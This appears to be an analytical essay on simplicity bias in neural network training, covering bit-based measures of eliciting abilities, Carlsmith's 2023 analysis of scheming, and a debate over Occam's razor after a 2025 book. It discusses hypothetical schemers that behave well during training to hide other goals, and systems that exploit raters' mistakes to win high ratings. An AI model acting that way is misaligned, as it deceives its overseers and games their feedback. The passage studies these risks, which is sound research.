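Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. The two cases can look identical before training. They use a small example to explain why eliciting an ability may take little information. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", all of which are correct. One example is enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. Choosing among three equally likely kinds takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while teaching arithmetic to a model that lacks it would take far more.

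Experiments agree with this. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance, while teaching it a new ability to the same level takes orders of magnitude more bits. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts trained weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits.

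These measurements are a better guide than the length of a phrase because they concern what a model does, but they also depend on the learner. Donoway and colleagues show that changing the training method can change the excess description length, even with the same data and starting weights, so the training method is part of the reference language.

The measure is insensitive to rules that rarely apply, which matters when measuring goals. Donoway and colleagues prove that a rule which saves Δ bits, but applies to only a share π of cases, improves the average by only about πΔ bits per example. Suppose that a model could be pursuing either a goal or its proxy, that the two lead to different actions in one situation out of 10,000, and that knowing the right one saves five bits there. The average difference would be 0.0005 bits per example, which would be lost in the noise of any normal test.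 A developer who wanted to know the length of a goal would have to fill the test with situations in which the goal and the proxy lead to different actions. None of these studies did this, because they were studying abilities.

### Carlsmith on simple goals

Some arguments about AI risk use simplicity to predict which goals a model will end up with. One adds simplicity to the counting argument about scheming. Nearly any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well during training. If training favours simple goals, it can produce a model with the simplest of these, which is probably simpler than the goal the developers intended.

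The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in a 2023 report on scheming, where he distinguished two meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity depends on how long the model's algorithm is when written in a programming language. Parameter simplicity depends on how many weights the network uses to implement the algorithm. An algorithm can be short in Python but use many weights, or the reverse. Only parameter simplicity gives an obvious reason for training to favor simpler algorithms, since weights that one task doesn't use are available for others.

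Carlsmith also doubts that a simpler goal saves much. A capable model needs concepts of people, honesty and instructions anyway, to predict what happens around it, so a goal only has to point to concepts the model already has. Suppose it has 2^50 of them, about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one, so the simplest goal saves at most 50 bits over any other. If each weight holds at least one bit, that is at most 50 weights, or one part in 20 billion of a model with a trillion weights.

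A difference of 50 bits is a negligible share of the network's capacity, but experiments on small networks suggest that it may still matter. If training works as it did in the networks that Mingard and colleagues started with small weights, each extra bit halves a function's probability, so a 50-bit difference makes the function with the shorter description about 10^15 times as likely. Whether this rule applies to the goals of large models is an open question, and the argument depends on the answer. The evidence for the rule comes from functions with 128 possible inputs, and Mingard and colleagues think that large models have other biases as well.

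Even under the exponential rule, one simple goal isn't enough to support the argument. The number of goals also grows exponentially with length, so the simplest one doesn't necessarily get most of the probability. Length matters only among functions that fit all the training examples. In the experiments with seven signals, a function that got a single example wrong was excluded, however simple it was. Scheming is a hard case because a schemer deliberately behaves well in training, so the examples can't exclude it.

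### Occam's razor after the 2025 book

After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, a dispute followed over Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An essay that shared the book's conclusion compared training data to a drawn shape, and the finished AI to a second shape that has to match it. It argued that a great many second shapes, most of them strange, would match equally well.

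A critic who also thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone objected that the picture leaves out the bias towards simple functions. Because of that bias, the question is whether the simplest function that fits the data is dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list that it is. The people who rate an AI system's answers make regular, predictable mistakes, so the function that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes, and a system that pursued high ratings to the limit would exploit them.

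The essay's author accepted that the bias exists but thought it too weak to remove the problem. Another participant added that several simple functions might fit the same data, and that a simple one might look very odd to someone who didn't see the underlying rule. The critic answered that people can get a good idea of the simplest function by looking at the data. Current language models seem fairly safe because they approximate text that people wrote. The critic expects the danger to come later, when AI systems train other AI systems on AI-generated data, too fast for anyone to check.

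The critic has the better evidence on the first point. In the experiment with seven signals, nearly all the functions that fitted the training half were useless on the other half, yet the trained networks did well on simple targets. But a bias towards simple functions does not favour the intended function over a proxy. In the experiment with coloured digits, the networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity were the ones that learned to rely on colour, because colour is simpler than handwriting for a network that starts with random weights.

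That ranking might not hold after pretraining. For a model that can already read digits, "the digit" may be as short a description as "the colour", just as "inclusive genetic fitness" is about as short as "human flourishing" for a language model. The training data then have to separate the two, and whether they do depends on whether they include images in which the colour doesn't match the digit.
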